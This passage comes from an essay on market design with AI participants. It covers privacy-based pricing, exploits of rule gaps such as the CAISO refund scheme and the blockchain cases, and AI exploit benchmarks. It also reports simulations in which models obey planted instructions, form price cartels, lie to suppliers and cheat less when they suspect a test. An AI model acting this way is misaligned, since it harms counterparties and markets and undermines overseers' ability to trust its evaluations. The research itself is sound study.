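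That bound covers even extremely unlikely series of prices. To produce the strongest evidence in one of Steinke's examples, the noise has to fall on the same side every time, which over 100 rounds happens once in 2^100 tries. A designer who is willing to ignore a small probability *δ* of failure can therefore prove a lower total. *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2018) credits the improved result, known as advanced composition, to Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan. In a standard form, the total after *T* rounds is

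*ε* × √(2*T* ln(1/*δ*)) + *Tε* × (e^*ε* − 1).

With *δ* at one in a million, the total for 100 rounds is 5.26 + 1.05, or about 6.3. Smith (2025) notes in *Advanced Composition* that when *ε* is small, the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. Over very many rounds, however, the second term becomes larger than the first.

| Rounds at *ε* = 0.1 | Basic composition | Advanced composition |
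|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 27 |

The advanced formula gives the smaller total only from about the 35th round onward. Even then it may not help Ana much, because with a total of 6.3 an observer can still go from 50% to 99.8% sure, and the corresponding limit on her gain from lying is almost the whole range from 0 to 1.

The designer can instead fix the total in advance and divide it among the rounds, which Steinke compares to budgeting money. Under basic composition, a total of 0.1 over 100 weeks allows 0.001 a week. The publisher in the e-book example would then choose between $5 and $10 with nearly equal probability. It would need 10,000 buyers instead of 100 to restore the 62% chance of choosing the better price.

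What Ana's reports reveal to different sellers adds up in the same way, even if the sellers never exchange data. An analyst can collect the prices from ten markets and combine the evidence. Each seller may stay within its own privacy budget while nobody tracks the total.

The limit is weaker for groups. If *k* participants change their reports, the parameter for the group is *kε*, because we can make the changes one at a time and each multiplies the probability of a result by at most e^*ε*. The same applies to one owner with *k* identities. At *ε* = 0.1, an owner with five identities can gain at most 39% of the range between the worst and best results, and one with 20 can gain at most 86%. McSherry and Talwar describe this limit on groups as automatic resilience to coalitions. It holds even if the members pay each other, whereas two bidders who can exchange money can defeat the second-price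 auction. But false names are often easy to create, and a few dozen leave almost no protection at this level of noise.

### What participants can still see

Some results, such as who gets a painting, can't be private because they have to depend on the bids. If a rule with *ε* = 0.1 gave Ana a one-in-three chance of the painting when she bid nothing, it could give her at most a 36.8% chance when she bid 10, so it would allocate the painting almost at random. Nissim and colleagues found a similar problem with revenue from a single item. If everyone values the item at nothing, one changed report can raise the best possible revenue from zero to the highest price anyone might pay.

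When there are many copies to sell, a designer can use a weaker condition called joint differential privacy. It limits how much Ana's report can affect what everyone else gets, but lets her own result depend fully on it. Ana can still learn from whether she won and what she paid. An agent that buys every day collects many such results, and an owner with several agents can pool them.

Differential privacy also doesn't hide facts about the market as a whole. If the e-book usually costs $10, anyone can infer that many people are willing to pay that much. If Ana resembles those people, a seller can guess her value before she has ever bid. She would gain almost nothing by lying, since her own report hardly affects the price. But a superhuman forecaster can still profit by reading these patterns better than others do.

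The seller also has to follow the rule. In the advertising slot auction, the seller herself exploited Ana's bid, and she can read every bid. She could promise to use the bids only through a noisy calculation, but random prices make cheating hard to detect. The exponential mechanism gives every allowed price some chance of being drawn, so a high price she chose after reading the bids looks the same as an unlucky draw. The mechanism is therefore credible only if somebody can check the draw.

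### Learning prices from patient bidders

A seller who learns from bids can lose as much as the bidders do. *Learning Optimal Reserve Price against Non-myopic Bidders* (Huang, Liu and Wang, 2018) describes a seller who offers a fresh copy of a good every day to buyers who value it at between 0 and 1. She charges 0.5 on the first day, and after that whatever price would have earned the most from the previous bids. A buyer who would refuse today's price anyway loses nothing by bidding almost zero, which brings down later prices. A buyer who wants the item can bid exactly today's price, which wins it without showing that he would have paid more. The price may end up close to zero. This is the reverse of the case in which a seller exploited a buyer whose learning algorithm she understood.

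In Huang and colleagues' design, the seller sets the price at random on a small share of days, so that large lies are costly. On the other days, she adds noise to each price's total past revenue, so that no single bid affects the totals much, and charges the price with the highest total.

Suppose the seller sets a random price on 10% of days and allows only multiples of 0.1. A bidder with a value of 0.8 who bids 0.5 misses a gain of 0.2 if the random price is 0.6, and 0.1 if it is 0.7. Each of these prices comes up at random about once in 110 days, so his lie costs him at least 0.0027 a day on average. He will bid roughly honestly if lying can't increase his future gains by more than that.

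To limit the future benefit without adding too much noise, the seller stores her totals in blocks. To get the total for the first 14 days, she adds the blocks for days 1–8, 9–12 and 13–14. Over 1,000 days, each bid enters only about ten blocks instead of up to 1,000 running totals, so she needs much less noise to hide it.

Making only the prices private would not be enough to prove that the bidder is roughly honest. If he changes today's bid and tomorrow's price moves, he may change tomorrow's bid too, and the two histories then differ in more than one bid. Huang and colleagues therefore make the stored blocks private. Everything that happens later, including the bidder's own responses, is then a calculation that starts from those blocks, so it can't reveal more about today's bid than they do.

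The design needs a very large market. The seller needs roughly *τ*/*α*⁴ sales, ignoring constants and logarithms, where *α* is the loss per sale she will tolerate and *τ* is the most times any bidder takes part. For *α* = 0.1 and *τ* = 100, that is a million sales. A website that sells a thousand slots a second would reach that number in 17 minutes, while a weekly auction would take about 19,000 years.

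Under the same formula, no bidder may take part in more than about one sale in 10,000. A large advertiser's agent could easily exceed that. The seller can also allow frequent bidders if they value gains in later sales less than gains in the current one. A bidder who values a gain in the next sale at 99% of the same gain now counts like one who takes part 100 times. But when sales are a millisecond apart, an AI agent has little reason to value the next one less.

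With several bidders and several copies a day, the seller runs an approximate second-price auction with a learned minimum price. The number of copies must be at least about √*n*/*α*³, where *n* is the number of bidders each day. At *α* = 0.1, there can be fewer copies than bidders only if more than a million people bid each day. Bidders must also see only their own results, so the design fails if the seller publishes winners and prices or if bidders share what they see.

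Noise can't help against a bidder who takes part in every sale and cares equally about all of them. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that no learning method can then guarantee the seller revenue close to that of the best fixed price. The seller can still announce a minimum price at the start and never revise it. Ana then has no reason to hide her value, however patient she is, but the seller must choose that price without learning anything from the bids.

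## Whether gaps in the rules can be closed

A seller who promises never to raise her minimum price could close the auction and open another with a higher one. Whether that breaks the promise depends on how carefully she wrote it. Rules can leave gaps of three kinds:

- Silence: the rules don't cover the case. Ana and Ben both bid 10, and nothing says who gets the painting.
- Wording against purpose: the rules give a result that their authors would have rejected. The seller refunds losing bidders' travel costs, so Cleo flies in first class with no intention of winning.
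- Faulty software: the program departs from the rules. It compares bids by their first digit, so it ranks 8 above 10.

### A refund rule in California

The most expensive of these gaps in California's electricity market was between a rule's wording and its purpose. The grid operator, CAISO, schedules power plants a day ahead and adjusts the schedule shortly before delivery. It normally pays the market price. If that price doesn't cover the bid of a plant it has told to run, CAISO makes up the difference under a rule called Bid Cost Recovery, so that plants don't lose money by following instructions. But the rule based this payment on the plant's bid, and a plant could bid up to twice its estimated costs for its lowest level of output.

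In 2010 a JPMorgan subsidiary controlled two plants that cost about $45 per megawatt-hour to run, when the market paid $30 to $35. They seldom ran and were losing money. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) describes what the traders did from September:

1. They asked about $90 per megawatt-hour for a plant's lowest level of output, which was 91 megawatt-hours.
2. For any output above that they bid −$30, which means they offered to pay CAISO to take it.
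3. CAISO's software considered the two bids together. If the plant could produce another 100 megawatt-hours, for example, the average price was only about $27, so the plant looked cheap and the software scheduled it.
4. On the day, they bid slightly more than the market price for the extra output, and the software often cut the plant back to its lowest level.
5. CAISO then owed the plant $90 for each of the 91 megawatt-hours. The cut also set one term of the payment formula to zero, so the traders kept their market revenue on top.

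On 22 September one plant spent $106,567 and earned $71,962 in the market, so it needed $34,605 to break even. It received $159,987 under the rule. By the end of March the two plants had lost $7.6 million at market prices and collected $34.6 million under the rule.

This was a hack in Schneier's sense, since the software accepted every bid. FERC's enforcement staff still treated it as fraud, because the bids "falsely appeared economic" and the traders expected them to lose money at market prices. In July 2013 JPMorgan agreed to pay a $285 million penalty and repay $125 million in profits over twelve such strategies in California and the Midwest. It admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied the violations.

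Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Grants CAISO's Request for Declaratory Order* (2013) says that CAISO discovered a flaw in the formula itself in 2011, that certain bidding practices had made the flaw worse, and that recalculating the payments was expected to recover $52 million.

CAISO's monitors noticed the bidding, and in March 2011 CAISO asked for a rule change to block it, but the traders kept exploiting other gaps after the first was closed. They began ten of the twelve strategies while FERC was already investigating, and the two grid operators had to request five rule changes in all. One strategy worked because the software planned only one day at a time. The traders bid −$30 for the last hours before midnight and $999 for the two hours after it, when the market price was about $12. A plant can't stop instantly, so CAISO had to pay $999 while the plant slowed down. According to FERC,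 the traders could usually predict the software's response because they had tested their bids and read the daily results. An AI system could carry out this kind of trial and error faster and on many more rules at once.

### Whether conduct that code permits is fraud

FERC could rely on a law against manipulation. In two American prosecutions over blockchain platforms, judges had to decide whether exploiting a flaw was fraud even though no rule forbade it.

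Mango Markets was an automated lending and trading platform. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg traded with himself to push up the price of its token. He used the inflated position as collateral to borrow about $110 million, which prosecutors say he never intended to repay. A jury convicted him in 2024. In 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian acquitted him of wire fraud and vacated his convictions for commodities fraud and manipulation. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* reports that the judge found no terms of service and no evidence that pressing "borrow" created a duty to repay. The platform had also measured the collateral itself, so Eisenberg had made no false statement to it.

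Prosecutors appealed, and in a filing of 22 December 2025 they argued that "borrow" ordinarily implies repayment and that Mango's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral. They also compared the platform to the software banks use to approve loans, and pointed out that people could pause it and did so after the money was gone. The acquittal apparently still stood in November 2026, when the judge in the other case compared the two.

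That case concerned Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, two brothers who ran an Ethereum validator, a computer that publishes new blocks of transactions. In April 2023 they exploited a flaw in a relay, the software that passes proposed blocks to validators, to take about $25 million from automated trading programs in 12 seconds. A jury could not reach a verdict in November 2025. *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026) reports that Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted them on 16 November 2026, finding that the government had not proved any "material misrepresentations". The brothers had sent the relay false data, but *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) explains that a bug made the false fields irrelevant to what the relay did. The faulty software that let the brothers take the money therefore also helped them in court.

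Clarke accepted that the scheme may have gone against the spirit of the relay's design, and did not rule on whether it was right or broke some other law. Supporters of the decision had feared that a conviction would let prosecutors write their own code of conduct for validators. That concern is reasonable, because participants can't obey an unpublished rule. But if published code is the only rule, whoever finds a bug first is free to exploit it, and that will usually be a superhuman strategist.

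The defence that the code permitted the conduct is also narrower than the slogan "code is law" suggests. Law360's *3 rulings show hurdles to proving market manipulation fraud* (2025) notes that the court in Eisenberg's case did not apply this defence to his trades on other exchanges, and instead judged those trades by their effect on the wider market. Both judges gave weight to the absence of terms of use. A platform could therefore strengthen its legal position cheaply by publishing terms that state the purpose of its functions and forbid other uses. Neither case involved a platform that had done so.

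Enforcing terms also requires somebody to enforce them against. In a 2026 trial over about $53 million taken from the exchange Uranium Finance, the defence argued that prosecutors couldn't show "whose fingers were on the keyboard", according to Law360's *CyberSec Pro Stole $53M In Uranium Finance Heist, Jury Told*. If an AI agent carries out the theft, there may be no person at the keyboard to identify.

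### AI systems that search contracts for flaws

Finding flaws in financial software used to take scarce human expertise. Anthropic's *AI agents find $4.6M in blockchain smart contract exploits* (December 2025) tested ten models on simulated copies of 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Together, the models broke 207 of the contracts and took $550 million in simulated funds. They might have read about some of those thefts in training, so the researchers looked separately at 34 contracts exploited after March 2025. Three of the newest models together broke 19 of these and took up to $4.6 million in simulated funds.

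The researchers then gave two models 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. GPT-5's search cost $3,476, or about $1.22 per contract. A thief would barely have broken even, but any developer could afford to check a contract at that price before launching it. Speed also matters, because a real attacker independently found one of the two flaws four days later and took about $1,000.

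*EVMbench* (February 2026), from OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm, tested how well models could find, repair or exploit about 120 flaws from past security reviews. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in roughly 70% of the exploitation tasks, compared with about a third for GPT-5, a model six months older. Models did less well at finding every flaw in a contract and at repairing flaws without breaking something else. A defender has to find every flaw while an attacker needs only one, so equal skill doesn't give them equal chances, though the defender can search first. Models have improved a good deal since these tests, which should help both sides.

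### Markets that read

A smart contract at least does the same thing each time it receives the same input, but a market where AI agents negotiate in ordinary language may not.

Suppose Ana's agent may send the seller's agent a 100-word message instead of a number. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible messages. The larger problem is that the rules don't determine what any of them does. "Other bidders have withdrawn, so please close the sale at 3" might have no effect on one model but win Ana the painting with another, and the effect can change when somebody updates the model. So even with a list of every message, a designer can't work out from the rules whether honesty is the best strategy, because that also depends on the model reading the message.

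*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market of this kind that Microsoft researchers built. Customers' agents searched for businesses, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents and paid. Some businesses tried to manipulate the customers' agents, using methods ranging from invented credentials to text posing as instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of these methods. When manipulators planted instructions, GPT-4o and two smaller open models sent them all their payments.

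The order of offers also mattered. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) summarises the Microsoft result as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed of response over quality, because agents tended to take the first proposal. This recreates the speed race of a continuous exchange, although the market's rules don't reward speed. Showing each agent all the offers at once, in random order, should remove the benefit of replying first, even if the agent still favours the offer it reads first.

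Random order wouldn't stop sellers from adjusting their descriptions. The same 2026 paper points out that a seller can learn which wording wins sales without knowing why it works, while the platform controls rankings and badges such as "Best Seller". The seller and the platform can both profit from the same weakness in buyers' agents without colluding. Human shoppers differ in what fools them, but copies of an AI model share the same biases, so a trick that works on one copy will probably work on the others.

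A newer test suggests that warranties are a partial remedy. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o agents play both buyers and sellers. Sellers knew whether their goods were of high or low quality and could advertise them as either. They misrepresented quality when customer ratings were the only check on them, but did so less when they could attach a warranty backed by a deposit. A dissatisfied buyer could pay a small fee to claim the deposit.

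Suppose high-quality goods sell for 10 and cost 6 to make, while low-quality goods cost 2. A seller gains 4 by honestly selling high-quality goods and 8 by passing off low-quality goods as high-quality. If the seller must put down a deposit of 5, which goes to the buyer when she successfully challenges a false claim, a lying seller who is challenged gains only 3. If a challenge costs the buyer 1, she gains 4 by exposing the lie, so she has a good reason to check.

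This works because the market reduces a seller's claim to one of two categories, which anyone can verify after the sale. The seller can still write persuasive text about everything else. The experiment also used a single model that was already old by 2026, so it provides little evidence about sellers who could find a claim that is technically true but misleading.

### Influencing which rules a regulator picks

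A regulator who finds a gap can change the rules, but participants may be able to predict the change and profit from it. Suppose Ana and Ben bargain through AI agents in free text, and they usually split the gains evenly. A new model appears that would let Ana talk Ben's agent into a worse deal, so the regulator allows only numerical offers. The new model has no advantage in numerical bargaining, so nobody uses it. Ana still gains from its arrival, because numerical bargaining happens to suit her better than free text did.

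Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, call this the Poisoned Apple effect. In their main example the regulator wants the fairest outcome:

| | Fairness | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new model | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| New model, old rules | 0.976 | – | – |
| New model, new rules | 0.990 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

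Alice would have used the new model under the old rules, so the regulator switches to new ones. Neither side then uses the model, but Alice is still better off at Bob's expense.

To find out how often this happens, Shapira and colleagues used records of 80,100 simulated games of bargaining, trade and persuasion between 13 language models. The records came from GLEE, a general benchmark for comparing how models behave in such games, which was not designed to study this effect. The researchers made more than 50,000 comparisons of outcomes with and without a given model. Of the cases where adding the model helped one side and hurt the other, up to about three in ten were Poisoned Apples. After 43% to 53% of releases, the regulator's previous rules were no longer the best available.

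Letting the regulator ban one model raised the share of Poisoned Apples from 25.0% to 40.6% in bargaining with a fairness goal, and from 18.3% to 35.7% in persuasion with an efficiency goal. The regulator's best response to a new model may be to ban a different one and also change the rules, which gives a release more ways to shift the outcome. The share fell again once the regulator could ban enough models.

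These calculations cover two-sided games and assume a regulator who knows the equilibrium under every set of rules and always switches to the best, even for a gain in fairness of 0.014. A real regulator would often not notice such a small gain, or not bother to act on it. The calculations also don't cover how a developer would decide what to release. But a predictable regulator is easier to steer, and a superhuman strategist could work out the regulator's response in advance. Strategy-proof rules offer some protection, since any competent AI model would bid honestly under them, and a new model would give the regulator little reason to change the rules.

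### Specification, testing and emergency halts

Designers have three main tools for closing gaps: writing the rules as precise mathematics, having AI systems attack the market before it opens, and keeping the power to stop it.

| | Silence | Wording against purpose | Faulty software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal specification | Closes gaps within the model | Helps if someone can write the purpose as a test | Closes most of the gap |
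| AI-run testing | Finds some unforeseen cases | Finds odd results for people to judge | Finds many flaws, without proving that none remain |
| Emergency halt | Gives people time to decide | Limits the loss | Limits the loss if it is quick enough |

Writing a formal specification would have forced somebody to decide who wins a tie, because a specification has to give a result for every input it recognises. A proof that the program matches the specification would also have exposed the comparison of first digits. But if a rule is badly worded, a specification that copies it will contain the same mistake.

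CAISO could have stated the purpose of Bid Cost Recovery as a separate test requiring that a payment never exceed the plant's loss. On 22 September 2010 the payment exceeded the loss by $125,382. A checking program would have found that the rules failed this test before anyone placed a bid, because they let plants charge twice their costs. CAISO would then have had to decide whether it meant to allow that. Such a test is most useful for exposing disagreements about purpose while they are still easy to settle.

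AI testers could search for such cases much more widely than staff can, if somebody tells them what counts as a bad result. This testing is most needed in markets that interpret ordinary language, because they have no specification to check. Its results also go out of date fastest there, because a test with this year's models doesn't show how next year's will respond to the same message. The operator therefore has to repeat the test whenever an important model changes. A simulated market like that of Lei and colleagues makes this practical, but its agents may miss problems that a stronger participant would find.

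An operator can halt an exploit without having foreseen it or fully understanding it. In October 2010 JPMorgan's traders changed a Michigan plant's bids so that the Midwestern grid operator would have owed them about $2.5 million for power that took $123,000 of gas to produce. An employee of the grid operator overrode the software and prevented this. Staff had time to act because the market set its schedule a day ahead. Nobody could have intervened in the 12 seconds that the Peraire-Bueno brothers needed, and Mango's managers paused their platform too late. A designer who relies on halts must therefore delay payments long enough for a person or program to examine them.

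Bidders can also exploit the power to halt a sale. If a suspicious bid cancels it, Ben can submit one under a false name whenever he is about to lose.

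## Whether AI participants use omitted channels

Designers can't close every gap in the rules, so the harm from the remaining gaps depends largely on whether capable AI systems look for and use them. Capability alone may lead them to do so, because cartels and lies can be profitable and a system that is good enough at making money will find them. In that case, the most profitable models should also behave worst. Their behavior may instead depend on the habits that developers train into them. Two equally capable models could then behave quite differently, and a developer should be able to remove the misconduct and keep the skill.

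Hoshino and colleagues' models were mostly honest under deferred acceptance, but they could only submit a ranking, so the result doesn't settle whether AI participants use omitted channels.

### Cartels between vending machines

The most direct evidence comes from *Vending-Bench 2*, a business simulation by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. A model starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco and has one simulated year to make money. It emails suppliers to order stock, sets prices and handles refund requests. Some suppliers try to cheat it. Andon Labs tells the model that only its final bank balance counts.

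In Vending-Bench Arena, a competitive version of the benchmark, several models run vending machines at the same location. They can email each other and may trade or cooperate, but each gets its own score. Petersson, a co-founder of the company, explained in the talk *Vending-Bench* (2026) that the set-up gives models a reason to misbehave but never prompts them to.

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 competed with GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 in a vending simulation. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), the models wrote to each other under pseudonyms, and GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price but soon sold below it. Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games. It also broke 11 truces, while GPT broke two and Kimi broke one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test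 Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, but later moved towards similar deals. The broken truces fit the theory, because a seller who undercuts a price cartel gains at once, as Ben does when he cheats a ring in a first-price auction.

In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported four games among three newer models. None of the models colluded. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times.

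| Model | Average balance when playing alone | Cartels in the Arena | Lied to suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | In six of six games | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | In none of four | Yes |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | In none of four | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | In none of four | Yes |

All three newer models deceived suppliers. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a rival supplier that it paid $1.00, and the rival matched the false price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for, and Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. If training explains why Opus 5.5 turned down cartels, that training didn't stop it from deceiving suppliers.

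The results don't support the idea that the most profitable models behave worst. GPT-6 Astra earned more than any other model, $15,515 on average, and Andon Labs never found it lying. GPT-6 Sol, from the same company, earned slightly less and was the first GPT model that Andon Labs caught lying to suppliers.

### What a few games can show

The difference between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 is unlikely to be due to chance. If a cartel had been equally likely in each of their ten games, the probability that the six cartels would all occur in Opus 5's six games and none in Opus 5.5's four would be 1 in 210. But the two models faced different rivals, which may explain part of the difference. Opus 5 played against GPT-5.6 Sol, which was ready to discuss a minimum price, while neither of Opus 5.5's rivals ever took part in a cartel.

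Four games are also too few to show that Opus 5.5 never colludes. A model that joined a cartel in half of its games would still play four games without joining one about 6% of the time. The thirty rejections are better evidence because they show that the model saw the opportunity and declined it, although many of them may come from the same game.

Price collusion fell and then rose across earlier Claude models. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 joined fewer price cartels and made less money than its predecessors. Two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described five Arena games in which Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start a cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted some invitations and GPT-5.5 accepted none. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to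 collude, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also wrote about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more occasions to propose a deal, but a larger share of its emails was also about coordination.

Fable 5's cartels didn't make it rich. It finished behind both of its rivals.

Anthropic said it had removed a part of Opus 4.8's training that was meant to develop business skills, and Petersson linked the model's lower earnings to that change. If that is right, the same training may have taught earlier Claude models both to bargain well and to form cartels, and developers may find it hard to teach only the bargaining. Nobody has tested this by training two models that differ only in that training. Opus 5.5 also earned less than Opus 5, but its refusal to join cartels can't be the reason, because neither model had rivals in the runs being compared.

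### Models that recognise the test

These models often suspect that the business isn't real. Fable 5 thought about skipping a refund because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". In one run it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and later proposed it to a competitor.

新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news video, relays Andon Labs' account that Claude Fable 5.2 recalled details from the benchmark's paper, such as how the simulation sets demand for each product. The model took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and a customer's complaint for an exam question. It also ordered in small quantities and bargained weakly, and it finished twelfth on the benchmark.

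A model that suspects its market isn't real may become more or less likely to collude. If it thinks its customers are imaginary, it may treat price-fixing as a move in a game, but if it suspects an examiner, it may turn down a cartel that it would have joined in a real market. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a coding test with a tempting shortcut. Adding one line to the instructions, describing the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative, since it comes from one task and a few days' work.

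Anthropic's own audits don't resolve the problem. As cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the audits linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 32% of transcripts for Opus 5, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2, but gave little or no indication of how the behaviour changed. Opus 5.5 could therefore have made some of its thirty refusals because it thought it was being tested, though that wouldn't easily explain why it went on lying to suppliers.

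Andon Labs has tried to avoid this problem by giving models real shops, a café and radio stations to run. In its newest benchmark, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models invent online businesses and compete for real profits. But Petersson acknowledges that nobody can rerun a real business under the same conditions with a different model in charge.

### High prices without any messages

Sellers can keep prices high without writing to each other. In an experiment that Lee (2026) summarises in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had copies of GPT-4 set prices for two competing firms over 300 rounds. The models could see past prices and keep short notes, and were instructed to maximise long-run profit. Prices soon rose above the competitive level. Apparently harmless changes to the wording of the instructions affected how far prices rose, and the models' notes suggested that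 they were avoiding price cuts to prevent a price war.

Both firms in that market used the same model, but real competitors may use different ones. Lee therefore put four firms in a market and ran them with the cheapest current models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek, alone and in combination. Each unit cost 1 to make. The competitive price was 1.33, and the firms' joint profit was highest at a price of 2.05. If three firms charge 2.05 and the fourth cuts its price to 1.50, the fourth firm's profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34 and each rival's falls to 0.08, so every firm has a strong reason to undercut the others.

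Lee's collusion index is 0 when firms earn the competitive profit and 1 when they earn as much as a monopolist would. Each row below covers 20 runs of 200 rounds.

| Firms | Average price | Collusion index | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 |
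| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 16 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 |

The negative index for GPT doesn't mean that its firms competed. Their prices usually drifted so far above 2.05 that many customers stopped buying.

Lee concludes that the tendency to collude is a property of the model. The models all came from the cheapest tier and used little or no step-by-step reasoning, yet they behaved very differently, which suggests that training explains the differences better than ability does. Some of the highest prices also came from poor reasoning. In four of the Gemini runs, all four firms got stuck at 3.00, the price they happened to open with, and earned less than half of the competitive profit. The models described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, but any one firm could have raised its profit from about 0.03 to 0.49 by cutting its price to 2.00. A better strategist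 would have noticed this, so greater ability would have lowered prices in this case.

Mixing models did less to prevent collusion than Drexler's argument for diverse systems might suggest. On average, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than uniform ones. Profits in the market with one model of each kind were close to competitive levels, but no single mixture differed significantly from the uniform markets after Lee corrected for testing seven mixtures.

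In the mixed markets, Gemini kept prices up but did not profit most. It always opened at 3.00 and settled at the highest price, while its partners priced a few cents below it and took its customers. DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. A regulator that fined whoever had raised the price would therefore miss the firms that gained most.

### Market failures that look like collusion

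High prices and missing trades can occur without a cartel. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), Struski, Swistak and colleagues repeated an experiment that the economist Vernon Smith ran with people in 1962. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers took turns posting offers in a continuous double auction, the format most stock exchanges use, trading as soon as two offers met. Each trader knew only its own value or cost. Full efficiency required six trades per round, or five and a break-even sixth, at prices around $2.00.

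People got there within five rounds. In the last round, Smith's subjects made six trades at an average of $2.03. Markets made up of copies of one AI model did worse on average over ten runs:

| Traders | Trades in the last round | Average price | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 91% |

GPT-5.4's traders often improved their offers by a cent at a time without ever closing the gap, so worthwhile trades didn't happen. The smaller, less capable model produced the most efficient market. An investigator who saw only the prices and the small, repeated cuts might suspect collusion, but Struski and colleagues argue that such signs are hard to interpret when the models don't reliably reach the competitive price.

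In 2025, Agrawal and colleagues let sellers in a double auction chat. They found that the sellers coordinated, and that monitoring combined with limits on messages reduced the coordination. To distinguish coordination from the clumsy bargaining that Struski and colleagues observed, a researcher has to compare the same models with and without chat. Otherwise an operator could spend its enforcement budget pursuing a suspected cartel when the problem is that participants won't accept offers.

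AI traders might also coordinate against other investors. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) introduces research by Winston Wei Dou and Itay Goldstein on how informed AI speculators could jointly manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy after a price rises and sell after it falls. Suppose a share is worth $10, and Ana's and Ben's systems both have that information. If both buy at an average of $11, the price reaches $12. Trend-followers then push it to $14, and the two systems sell at an average of $13. They gain $2 a share and leave the trend-followers with shares worth $10. Neither system can move the price enough alone, and each has to avoid selling early because that could end the rise.

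In this example, the exchange allows every order. The designer's model omits the trend-followers' habit of chasing prices. A trader that plans several steps ahead can exploit that habit better than one that reacts to the latest price, so ability matters more here than in Lee's markets.

### What ends collusion once it has formed

An operator who discovers collusion might remove the reward for it, punish it or expel one of the participants. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested all three responses, using a checking task instead of a market. Two agents each inspected a piece of code and then accepted or rejected the other's work. The rules let an agent accept only if it had the other's complete log, but messages between them were too short to contain one, so an agent that obeyed the rules had to reject everything. But agents earned points for judging the work correctly, and accepting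 usually earned more than rejecting.

Cahyono took pairs of agents that had fallen into accepting each other's unverified work and restarted them with one thing changed. There were 15 pairs for each of three models. The figures are the share of later rounds in which both agents still accepted each other's work.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
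| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, and the agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained penalty for each violation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

After one agent was replaced, whether the pair colluded again depended on the reward. Without the reward, the new agent always rejected and the collusion stopped, although the remaining agent usually kept accepting. With the reward, the pair was colluding again within five rounds in 15 of 30 runs for GPT-6-Luna, 15 of 15 for DeepSeek and 13 of 15 for Gemini. By contrast, collusion between simpler pricing programs that learn by trial and error tends to break down when they meet a new rival.

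Removing the cause worked best. Once Cahyono let complete logs through, the agents accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work.

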